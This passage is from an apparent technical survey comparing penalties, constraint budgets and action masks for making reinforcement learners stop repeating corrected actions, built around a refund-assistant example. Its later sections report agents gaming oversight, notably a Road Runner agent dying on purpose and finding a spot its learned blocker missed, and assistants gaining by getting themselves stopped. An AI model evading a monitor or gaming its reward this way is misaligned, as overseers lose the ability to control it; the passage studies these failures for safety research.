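A penalty of about 7.6 lowers the probability of a repeat to one in a thousand, and a penalty of about 14.5 lowers it to one in a million. Each further tenfold reduction requires increasing the penalty by about 2.3. If approving earns 5 more than the other actions, both penalties have to be 5 larger.

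If the probability of repeating a corrected action is 0.001 per visit to the state, the chance of at least one repeat over a thousand visits is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Keeping that chance to about 1% over a million visits requires a repeat probability of about $10^{-8}$ per visit, which takes a penalty of about 19. A penalty of 50 lowers the probability to below $10^{-21}$, so no shop would see a repeat in practice.

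In theory, then, it takes little to get from "almost never" to "never". But this assumes that the rewards stay the same and that training reaches the optimum, and either assumption can fail. In practice training can fall short, as in the GRPO runs, where multiplying the penalty by eight barely reduced violations.

### Rewards that cannot forbid

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, and a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns the additional reward

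$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a long run these additions cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, because the learner loses on leaving each later state exactly the discounted potential it gained on entering it. Every policy's total changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

This is a limitation for corrections. Suppose the designer gives the state after a wrongful refund a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The assistant then receives a penalty of 9 for approving the refund. When the next customer arrives, it leaves the bad state and receives 10, which is discounted to 9 at the time of the approval and cancels the penalty. If approving was optimal under the original reward, it remains optimal whatever potential the designer chooses. Abel and colleagues note that the same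 holds for potentials that change over time, so updating them after each correction would not help.

Shaping can still help when the original reward already makes the corrected action a poor choice, by steering the learner away from it sooner without changing what it eventually learns. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential-based rewards are the only additions certain to preserve the best policies. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, this proof assumes complete transition dynamics, and later work derived a similar result from weaker assumptions.

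Rewards outside this class can have odd results. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles. Its designers had rewarded it for moving towards a goal but had not penalised it for moving away, so it earned more reward with each lap. A penalty that stops the learner from taking an action it would otherwise prefer must also be outside the class, and the designer must check its side effects case by case.

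### Avoiding the whole situation

A learner can reduce its penalties by avoiding the situation in which it makes the mistake. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example that is easy to adapt to the shop. The assistant first decides whether to handle a refund request or pass it to a colleague. If it handles the request, it can ask for proof, which earns a reward, or approve the refund, which incurs a cost. The best policy is to handle every request and always ask for proof.

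They prove that a well-known algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), does not find this policy. CPO limits how far the policy moves in each update, and while the policy still has some cost, it uses the whole update to reduce that cost. As long as the assistant might approve, handling a request adds to the expected cost, so CPO never makes the assistant handle more requests. If the assistant handles half the requests at the start, it can never get more than half the attainable reward. A mask would remove this added cost, because handling a request could no longer lead to a wrongful approval.

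Wagner and colleagues propose requiring each update to achieve only a fraction of the possible cost reduction. The rest of the update can teach the assistant to ask once it has taken a request. In finite environments, the idealised form of their method converges to zero cost and the highest reward possible at that cost. This result applies only to the end of training, and they assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm.

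### Letting a budget set the penalty

It is hard to say how many units of reward a wrongful refund should cost, and easier to say how many wrongful refunds are tolerable. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the designer specify the second number. The environment returns a cost as well as a reward. For corrections, the cost can be 1 whenever the policy executes a corrected pair and 0 otherwise. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the task is to

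$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget. The usual way to solve this is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary soft penalty of $\lambda$ per repeat. After each round of training, the program adds $\eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$ to $\lambda$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and keeps $\lambda$ at or above zero. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the multiplier as a "learned price" of violating the constraint. In one of his examples, a drone can move to a busy area at high power or hover. Moving has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a latency-cost advantage of 1.4, while hovering has a reward advantage of 2.8 and a latency-cost advantage of 0.2. With a multiplier of 4, moving scores $5.2 - 4 \times 1.4 = -0.4$ and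 hovering scores $2.8 - 4 \times 0.2 = 2.0$.

If the shop tolerates a repeat in 0.1% of receiptless requests, the multiplier should settle at about 7.6, the penalty calculated above. If good ratings then make approvals worth 5 more, a penalty fixed at 7.6 lets the repeat probability rise to 13%. A multiplier would rise to about 12.6 and bring the probability back to 0.1%, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how large the rewards can get.

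However, the multiplier rises only when the repeat rate exceeds the budget. Starting from zero with $\eta = 1$, it can reach 7.6 only after the excesses add up to at least 7.6. If the program measures the repeat rate over 1,000 receiptless requests before each update, the policy must first wrongly approve at least 7,600 more requests than the budget allows. A larger step size or a higher starting value reduces this number but makes the penalty more likely to overshoot and make the policy too cautious.

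The adjustment can also be unstable. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy the best multiplier jumps from zero when the cost is below the budget to the maximum allowed value when it is above. Small updates avoid that jump but lag behind changes in the policy, so the penalty may still be low when violations begin and still be high after they have stopped.

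A policy trained with a penalty can still far exceed its violation budget. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a Lagrangian penalty with a 1% budget ended at a violation rate of 59% on a simulated quadrotor, while an override kept hard violations at zero by construction.

### A limit on the average

Even a multiplier that works perfectly limits only the expected cost, which is an average over everything the policy does. Suppose 1% of the shop's customers have no receipt, and the designer allows wrongful approvals in at most 1% of all requests. An assistant that approves all of these customers' requests meets that limit, so the multiplier stays at zero and the supervisor's correction has no effect.

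When many corrected pairs share one budget, the policy will also concentrate its violations where they add the most reward. A supervisor who has corrected fifty different mistakes may find that the assistant still makes the two that add the most. A table of exclusions doesn't allow this trade-off between corrections.

A designer can give every state its own constraint and its own multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) shows that a state's multiplier is then zero if the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, finite if the policy only just satisfies it, and infinite if no policy can satisfy it from that state. In practice, the program uses a large threshold in place of infinity.

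In a small discrete world, a table can hold all these multipliers. In a continuous one, a neural network has to estimate them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which this goes wrong. The network may extend a penalty from a dangerous state to safe states nearby. And when the policy changes and visits different states, further training can unintentionally erase penalties for states that are still dangerous, much like deleting entries from a table of corrections. The paper's method adds a quadratic penalty, which responds immediately to a violation, and trains the network towards a calculated target. In the paper's experiments, this made training more stable and improved both safety and reward, although the penalties are still estimates.

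### A budget of zero

Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) notes that a zero budget is therefore equivalent to safety in every state. On this definition, a CMDP with $d = 0$ imposes the same requirement as excluding every corrected pair, because a limit of zero on the average cost also rules out each individual violation.

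Penalty methods have trouble meeting that demand. Much of their theory relies on Slater's condition, which requires some policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the condition to prove that solving the problem with multipliers gives the same answer as solving the constrained problem directly. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) uses it to limit the multiplier. If total reward lies between 0 and $L$ and some policy's cost is $\rho$ below the budget, the best multiplier is at most $L/\rho$. With $L = 10$, a margin of 0.1 gives a limit of 100, and a margin of 0.001 gives 10,000. When the budget is zero, no policy can be below it because costs cannot be negative, so this limit no longer applies.

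A finite multiplier may still exist, and Balogh's result provides one for policies that take the highest value within a known range. None exists for a policy trained with KL regularisation, because every finite penalty leaves some probability of a repeat. Each repeat raises the multiplier, and nothing lowers it. In the refund example with $\eta = 1$, the repeat probability after $n$ updates is about $1/n$, assuming the policy adapts fully each time. The multiplier reaches 7.6 after about a thousand updates and 14.5 after about a million. It keeps rising for ever, though more and more slowly, whereas a table of exclusions would have stopped the assistant after the first correction.

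Experiments with zero budgets by He et al. bear this out. They trained simulated robots with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO. With a budget of 0.5 violations per episode, the average fell to 0.5, but with a budget of zero neither method reached zero, even after training had converged. Setting the budget below zero brought CPO to zero violations with a large loss of reward, and made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. Both methods reached zero violations, and performed comparably on the task, when given an additional cost function found by an evolutionary search. This function gave denser feedback than a signal that appears only on a violation, which suggests that where the penalty is applied can matter more than how strict the budget is.

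*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) keeps the hard requirement out of the reward by giving each action two values, the expected reward and a barrier that is either 0 or $-\infty$. The barrier is $-\infty$ if the action leaves any chance of exceeding the permitted damage later, and the learner can work it out separately from the rewards. Because the state includes the damage still allowed, the method can also enforce a limit such as "at most two violations in this run". Mathematically, it still excludes actions, including those whose harm comes later.

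### Constraints learned from human judgements

In most of this work a program reports the cost. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, learns it from people. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises the approach. People compare answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. One model learns a reward $r$ from the first set of comparisons, another learns a cost $c$ from the second, and training maximises the reward with a KL term and a budget for the expected cost. For a given multiplier, the optimum follows from the earlier formula with $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward:

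$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\tau}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. An answer that someone has marked as harmful becomes less likely, but the model can still produce it.

Recent variants strengthen the constraint in different ways. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a few very harmful answers count even when the average cost is low. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses oscillating multipliers with an update under which the final policy provably converges, not just the average over training.

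All of these methods still allow violations during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy that the system runs during training to stay within its limits, including the slightly altered policies that it runs only to collect comparisons. The method adds the logarithm of the remaining margin to the objective. As the margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls towards $-\infty$, which pushes the policy back from the boundary, and a cautious step size prevents any update from jumping across it. The method estimates the margin from people's yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer is acceptable, and deliberately keeps the estimate low.

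Chen and colleagues prove that if the starting policy is safe, then with high probability no policy during training crosses a limit. In their experiments the margins stayed positive throughout, while a multiplier method repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best reward. The guarantee requires many human judgements, and halving the permitted error multiplies the leading term of their bound on that number by 256. The logarithm acts as an infinite penalty, but it applies to the policy's average and not to any single answer, so a policy with a comfortable margin may still repeat an answer that someone has corrected.

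### The case for penalties

The best reason to use a penalty is that the supervisor often can't state an exact rule. Bista lists the need for a safety model or explicit rules as the main limitation of masks, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that knowing what to prune is difficult. A cost model trained on human judgements scores every case, including ones nobody has considered, and can score a slightly suspicious refund differently from an obvious fraud.

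Penalties can also reflect the amount of evidence. In Griffith and colleagues' formula with $C = 0.8$, each "wrong" divides the odds that the action is optimal by four. With $\tau = 1$, a penalty of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ also divides the odds of repeating the action by four. A designer can therefore add 1.39 for each correction and subtract it for each approval, without having to decide how much evidence justifies a ban. This limits the damage from one mistaken correction, whereas a mistaken exclusion can permanently remove the best action.

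A penalty also lets the assistant repeat a corrected action when the action is valuable enough. Suppose a customer without a receipt returns a heater that the manufacturer has recalled as a fire hazard, and getting it out of the customer's home is worth 12 more to the shop than asking for proof. An assistant that chooses the highest-valued action will approve the return despite a penalty of 5, as the supervisor would probably want, but an assistant with a mask will not. Wagner and colleagues, who argue for hard constraints, accept soft ones for things like battery use and wear, where some amount is normal and only the total matters.

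This flexibility depends on the accuracy of the reward that outweighs the penalty. A run of flattering ratings can outweigh it just as a recalled heater can, and the assistant may have needed correcting in the first place because its reward was wrong. A penalty too large for any error in the reward to outweigh would also stop the assistant from taking back the heater. Bista's design for a group of drones uses a multiplier to penalise poor network service, which the operator can tolerate up to a set limit, and a hard filter to change any movement that would bring two drones too close together.

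## Masks and penalties compared in training

A mask can act during training as well as afterwards, and it then affects what the policy learns. Suppose the refund assistant keeps learning after the supervisor has excluded approvals for customers without a receipt. It uses a policy gradient method, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. When the assistant takes action $a$ and earns a total reward of $G$ from then on, the method changes the score of every action $b$ in proportion to

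$$G\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[b=a] - \pi(b \mid s)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others. A positive reward therefore raises the score of the action taken and lowers the other scores, most of all those of probable actions.

### No gradient for a masked action

Without a mask, a reward of 1 for asking changes the scores in proportion to −0.665 for approving, +0.755 for asking and −0.090 for refusing. With the mask, approving has probability 0, so the changes are 0, +0.269 and −0.269. The program replaces the score for approving with the constant $-\infty$, which does not depend on the network's parameters, so no gradient flows back through it.

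Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the result is still a valid policy gradient. The theorem behind these methods requires the action probabilities to be differentiable in the parameters. In any given state, a mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy is therefore a policy like any other, and the update improves the policy that actually runs. (Their code uses $-10^8$ in place of $-\infty$, which makes no difference because $e^{-10^8}$ rounds to zero.)

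The proof assumes the mask for each state is fixed, but a table of corrections grows during training. Suppose the assistant approves a refund in the morning, the supervisor objects at noon, and the program trains on the day's data in the evening. Under the new mask, the morning's approval has probability zero, so the update contains the logarithm of zero. The program can avoid this by storing each action with the mask that applied when the policy chose it.

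Methods that learn action values also need the mask when they update those values. Q-learning estimates an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) restricts the choice of best action to the allowed ones. Otherwise, a high estimate for approving would make the assistant overvalue every situation that leads to a customer without a receipt, and it could not correct that estimate by trying the action.

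### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

A programmer can easily apply the mask when the policy chooses an action and forget it when computing the update. Suppose both allowed actions earn the same reward $c$, so there is nothing to learn. With the mask in both places, the average change to every score is zero. If the update uses the unmasked probabilities, the average change to the score of action $b$ is proportional to

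$$c\,\bigl(\pi_T(b \mid s) - \pi(b \mid s)\bigr).$$

For $c = 1$ this gives −0.665 for approving, +0.486 for asking and +0.179 for refusing, so the assistant comes to favour asking over refusing for no reason. For $c = -1$ the signs reverse, so the score for approving rises even though the assistant never approves anything, and it rises faster as approving becomes more probable.

Most algorithms subtract an average from the rewards, which should remove the constant $c$. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows that in language models it often doesn't. A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software that generates answers for training often samples only from the most probable tokens, which in effect masks the rest. Methods such as GRPO score each answer relative to a group, so the scores add up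 to zero over the group, but many training programs weight each answer by its length. If a correct answer of 100 tokens scores +0.5 and a wrong one of 300 tokens scores −0.5, the average per token is −0.25. Long answers fail more often, so this average tends to be negative.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters using truncated sampling, the results depended on how they treated answers that reached the length limit before they were finished. Counting these answers as failures made the policy more random, while leaving them out of the update made it less random. Without truncated sampling, the two choices gave indistinguishable results. In a model with 9 billion parameters, applying the sampling mask in the update raised accuracy on unseen problems by 8.8 percentage points after only ten training steps, compared with updating without the mask.

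Weighting each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, the usual remedy for data from a slightly different policy, doesn't help here. In the refund example the ratio is 0.335 for both asking ($0.245/0.731$) and refusing ($0.090/0.269$), so the weights shrink the erroneous change to a third of its size without changing its direction. With truncated sampling the ratio is usually close to 1, and in the experiments of Wang and colleagues the weights left 98% of the drift.

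Using the same mask again in the update does work. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the formula, which sets every score outside the sampled set to $-\infty$ before the softmax. Wang and colleagues list DeepSeek, Microsoft, Xiaomi and Cognition among the developers that now do this. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* avoided the problem by switching truncation off, but a mask that enforces a correction has to stay on.

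The prediction about randomness covers masks that remove the least probable actions, so it does not apply directly to corrections, where a supervisor usually objects to something the policy does often. The formula above holds for any mask, and the error is larger when the excluded action is probable.

### When most actions are invalid

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a simplified real-time strategy game. A worker earns 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it to the base, in games of at most 200 steps. Each action has eight parts, including the map cell of the unit that should act. Usually only two cells contain a unit the agent can command, so a random choice of cell is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

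One group of agents trained with a mask on the choice of unit and attack target. Other agents could choose any cell and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. Another group used the mask when sampling actions but not in the update. All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four runs per setting. The researchers also tested the masked agents after removing the mask. The table gives the average final score, where 40 counts as solving the task.

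| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask in sampling only | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents earned their first point within 250 to 400 steps on every map. The penalised agents needed 2,000 to 17,000 steps, and on the three larger maps they had learned almost nothing by the end. The penalty was also hard to set. On the smallest map, agents solved the task with a penalty of 0.01, but with a penalty of 1 they learned to avoid invalid choices and harvest nothing. Plain PPO behaved similarly in LavaGrid, where it mostly stood still.

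Agents that used the mask only in sampling did surprisingly well, and on the smallest map they learned to cross to the other side for more resources. But their policies changed far more with each update, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents that used the mask in both sampling and updates. Huang and Ontañón suspected that leaving the mask out of updates would do more harm in harder tasks, and the language-model results six years later support this.

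The table does not support a general conclusion about corrections. The invalid actions in this game offered the agent no advantage, and they were so numerous that an agent without a mask spent nearly all its time on them. By contrast, removing one of the refund assistant's three actions saves very little exploration. The study also measured how fast the agents learned, and a correction may be worth enforcing even if it slows learning.

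### Penalties that spread to other situations

Penalties can also discourage an action in states where it is needed, even when there are few actions to choose from. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that walks down a corridor to a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" is useless, so training lowers its score. The network uses the same parameters everywhere, so the score also falls at the staircase, where descending is the only way forward. The agent may rarely try descending by the time it gets there.

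They prove a bound for policies whose scores are linear in a set of features. If $n$ actions start out equally likely, the probability of the suppressed action in the unvisited state is at most

$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

after $T$ updates, where $K_T$ adds up the suppression from each update. This requires that the action is worse than some valid alternative in every state visited so far, and that the features of those states overlap with those of the unvisited one. In the deep networks they tested, the correlation between such features was between 0.4 and 0.8.

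Suppose the refund assistant's features for customers with and without a receipt are vectors of equal length with a correlation of 0.8. Training lowers the score for approving by 7.6 relative to the other actions when there is no receipt, which is enough to cut repeats to one in a thousand. This also lowers the relative score by about 6.1 for customers who have a receipt. If the scores for those customers were also 2, 1 and 0 before training, the probability of approving a valid refund drops from 0.665 to about 0.005. Because the assistant then almost never approves such refunds, it will also rarely earn the reward that would teach it to approve them.

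A common remedy is to reward the policy for staying random, which keeps the probability above some floor but slows learning. A mask avoids the problem because the masked action receives no gradient that could spread. Spreading can be useful, though, when the supervisor would also object to similar actions. If refunds for torn receipts are also unwanted, a penalty that spreads to them removes the need for a separate correction.

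### When someone removes the mask

Without the gradient, the network also doesn't learn that the masked action is bad, and the action's score can rise while the mask is on. Suppose approvals for customers with a receipt earn rewards, and their score goes up by 5. With the same correlation of 0.8, the score for approving without a receipt goes up by 4, to 6. The mask hides this increase, but if someone removes it, the assistant approves 99% of refund requests without a receipt, compared with 66.5% before the correction.

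Huang and Ontañón's agents performed worse after the mask was removed, as the last column of the table shows. On the two largest maps, they chose an invalid cell at least 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón stress that these agents still did much better than those trained with penalties, which is true of the three larger maps. On the smallest map, the agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40 and made almost no invalid choices, while the agents without their mask scored 33.5 and made about 80 invalid choices per game.

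Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, propose to teach the network the mask. They add to the training loss

$$\lambda \sum_{a \text{ invalid}} \pi(a \mid s),$$

the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to invalid actions, multiplied by a constant. In their factory schedules, they recommend this for permanent rules such as the order of production steps, and an ordinary mask for machine breakdowns, which are temporary and not worth learning. The same distinction would suit lasting and temporary corrections. Their experiments do not include a test with the mask removed. The loss also weakens as it succeeds: its gradient on the score of a single invalid action is $\lambda\,\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$, which shrinks towards zero along with the probability. It is a soft penalty on what the policy proposes,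 and the mask still has to do the excluding.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) add a loss to Q-learning that pushes the value of each forbidden action below that of every valid one by a fixed margin. Without this loss, an action that the system merely rejects looks almost as good as the best available action. They tested the method in a maze with 15 actions, only three of which worked in any given room. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit 20% of the time and kept attempting forbidden actions. With the extra loss, the agent attempted fewer of them and found the exit more reliably.

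Zabounidis and colleagues train the network to also predict which actions are valid, and after training they use these predictions in place of the mask. In tests on games with many actions, this reduced the score only from 43.9 to 43.2, while the scores of agents trained with an ordinary mask collapsed when it was removed. Because the predictions can be wrong, they cannot guarantee that a mistake is never repeated. The researchers found that accuracy matters most for actions that are rarely valid, because these may be the only way to make progress.

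### Masks against penalties for safety rules

In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues handle rules that depend on earlier events by attaching a logical formula about the past to each action. An action is allowed only while its formula is true. For the refund assistant, the formula for approving a refund might be "the customer has shown proof of purchase at some point in this conversation". To check a formula, the program needs only the current facts and the truth values of the formula's parts one step earlier, so the memory it needs depends on the length of the rule, not the length of the conversation.

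They prove that a learner under such a mask can still find the best policy that obeys the rules, as it can behind a fixed shield. The proof adds these truth values to the state, so that the current state determines which actions are allowed. It assumes that the rules always allow at least one action.

Their experiment compares masking with a restraining bolt, which gives the agent additional rewards depending on whether it follows a logical rule. A simulated robot serves food and drinks to four guests at a party. It must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone a second drink or a second snack. Over ten runs of 4,000 episodes, the masked robot received more reward and learned to complete all four deliveries sooner. The robot with the restraining bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times.

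That number may make the bolt look worse than it is. Both robots explored by taking a random action 20% of the time, and a reward cannot prevent a random action from breaking a rule. The masked robot chose its random actions only from the permitted ones. The count is therefore good evidence that penalties do not make exploration safe, but it does not show how well the robot with the bolt had learned the rules.

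Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of enforcing safety on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. Besides masking, they tested replacement, which swaps an unsafe choice for a random safe action or one from a backup controller, and projection, which changes it to the nearest safe action. Agents trained with any of the three methods never violated the safety limits. Ordinary algorithms without this protection did, even after their rewards had stopped improving. The protected agents learned about as fast or faster and reached comparable final performance.

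Replacement was more stable and earned more reward than masking or projection. Agents trained with replacement also came to need almost no interventions, while the rates for masking and projection stayed higher. However, the researchers counted how often the system had to change an action only for replacement and projection. A masked agent cannot propose an unsafe action, so for masking they measured the size of the set of safe actions instead. The intervention rates therefore cannot show whether a masked agent learned more or less than the others.

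All three methods also relied on a mathematical model of the pendulum or quadrotor to work out which actions were safe. A supervisor's corrections don't provide such a model, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the methods would compare if they had only a list of past mistakes to work from. Krasowski and colleagues found masking especially easy to implement for separate actions, like those of the refund assistant. It was harder for continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, because their version approximated the set of safe actions by a box and could exclude safe actions outside it.

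### Why a penalised action comes back

A large enough penalty should keep a policy that takes the highest-valued action from repeating a mistake, provided the learned values continue to reflect the penalty. Suppose the assistant learns from its 10,000 most recent requests and has made no wrongful approval in that time. None of those examples contains the penalty, so as other updates change the shared parameters, nothing in the data stops the value of approving from rising again. The more effectively the penalty prevents wrongful approvals, the sooner penalised examples drop out of the training data. This is an example of what researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

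*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) shows that deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate action values, can return to mistakes they had learned to avoid. In the paper's simplest game, a player moves left or right on a slope. The reward increases with height, but a player who goes too far falls off the top, so the solution is to turn back above a certain height. A deep Q-network quickly learned this, then drifted into always moving right and fell again. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the network settled into a constant rate of failure. Lipton and colleagues argue that a larger penalty does not solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the training data along with the failures.

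One remedy trains a separate network to predict whether a catastrophe is a few steps away. Half of that network's training examples come from a permanent store of states that preceded earlier catastrophes. The program multiplies the predicted probability by a constant $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the values that the main network learns. In the slope task, every agent trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the main network more of its old catastrophes had not worked.

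In the Atari game Seaquest, the same method increased the score but left the number of lost lives about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that trading lives for points may have been worthwhile for the agent. If so, the penalty was too small to prevent the deaths, even if the agent remembered the danger. They prove that if the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, but this result does not limit the number of catastrophes.

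A table of excluded pairs is stored outside the network, so training cannot erase it. Training can still overwrite what the network learned from a correction, and its unmasked output will then be the excluded action again.

### Human blocking in Atari games

*Trial without Error* showed this in an experiment that combined a penalty with blocking. The researchers forbade one thing in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each forbidden action with a safe one, and penalised the agent for the attempt.

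A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set its threshold low, accepting that it would block some acceptable actions so that it would miss fewer forbidden ones. For comparison, another agent went through the same period of human blocking and afterwards received only penalties. In Pong and Road Runner, each penalty was larger than the highest total score the agents achieved, so an agent could not come out ahead by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited all rewards to between −1 and 1, which ruled out such a large penalty.

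Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalised agents caused far fewer, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to fall to zero in any game. The agents with the Blocker caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

To find out why penalties did not stop the Pong agent, the researchers counted how often the blocked agent attempted the forbidden action after it had mastered the game. They varied whether it sampled its actions and whether it was still learning. The table shows attempts per episode.

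| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts became more frequent when the agent always took its most probable action, and they stopped only when learning was switched off as well. This suggests that random sampling was not the main cause, and the researchers concluded that the agent was forgetting. They also tracked the probability it gave to the forbidden action, which kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Sampling did cause some attempts. With learning switched off, the agent that sampled still made about three in a thousand episodes, as one would expect of a softmax, which gives every action some probability.

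This agent had received a penalty for every attempt and still forgot, so the Blocker had to stay on permanently to prevent the consequences. The Blocker also worked for other Pong agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

These early experiments used small networks that learned each game from scratch, so their rates of forgetting cannot be applied to current systems. But the learned multipliers that Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied in 2026 can lose penalties in the same way.

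In Road Runner, the agent found a way around a learned Blocker. It could gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then replayed part of the first level, which was easier than the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, a position the Blocker failed to recognise as dangerous. Deaths rose to about 0.002 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and trained the Blocker again. This brought the rate down to 0.0001, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but did not eliminate deaths.

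A classifier that misses one case in a thousand would do well on a fixed set of test examples, but an agent that earns rewards from the missed cases will search for them and can reuse any it finds. A table would have blocked the corner after one correction, but only for exactly the same image.

The human effort also limits this approach. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a forbidden action about once every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of such attempts:

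$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames. If its attempts had been that rare from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. An overseer of a mostly well-behaved system therefore needs another source of examples, such as an agent that searches for catastrophes in a simulation.

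## What the learner makes of being corrected

When a supervisor blocks an action, the program still has to record something in the training data. It can credit the learner with the supervisor's replacement action, give it no credit, penalise it or end the episode. The customer is equally safe in every case, but the choice determines whether the learner gains by trying the blocked action again.

### What a blocked attempt earns

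Suppose the refund assistant tries to approve a refund without a receipt, and the supervisor blocks this and asks for proof instead. Let $x > 0$ be the reward for approving, $R$ the reward for asking, and $V$ the discounted reward from all later requests. An assistant that asks without first trying to approve gets $R + V$. The table shows when trying to approve would earn more.

| What the program credits | Total for the attempt | The attempt pays if |
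|---|---|---|
| Own reward and the replacement's | $x + R + V$ | always |
| Own reward only | $x + V$ | $x > R$ |
| Own reward minus a penalty $c$ | $x - c + V$ | $x > R + c$ |
| The replacement's reward only | $R + V$ | never, but it ties |
| Nothing | $V$ | $R < 0$ |
| Nothing, and the episode ends | $0$ | $R + V < 0$ |

The apparent mistake in the first row could easily happen. A reward model might score the assistant's draft before the supervisor sees it, and the customer's rating of the supervisor's reply might then go into the same record. In the fourth row, the assistant has no incentive to learn to ask, and if asking took any effort, it would do better to leave the work to the supervisor.

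The last two rows work only if the learner loses reward by being stopped. An assistant that loses a point for every customer still in the queue would score highest by getting itself stopped at the first customer.

Balogh studies these incentives in a small simulation, the water world, where one neural network supervises another. At each step, someone becomes thirsty with probability 0.5, and the learner then has two steps to bring water. Bringing it earns a token of thanks worth 3, while the learner's own task earns $r_o$ per step. Missing the deadline counts as a violation.

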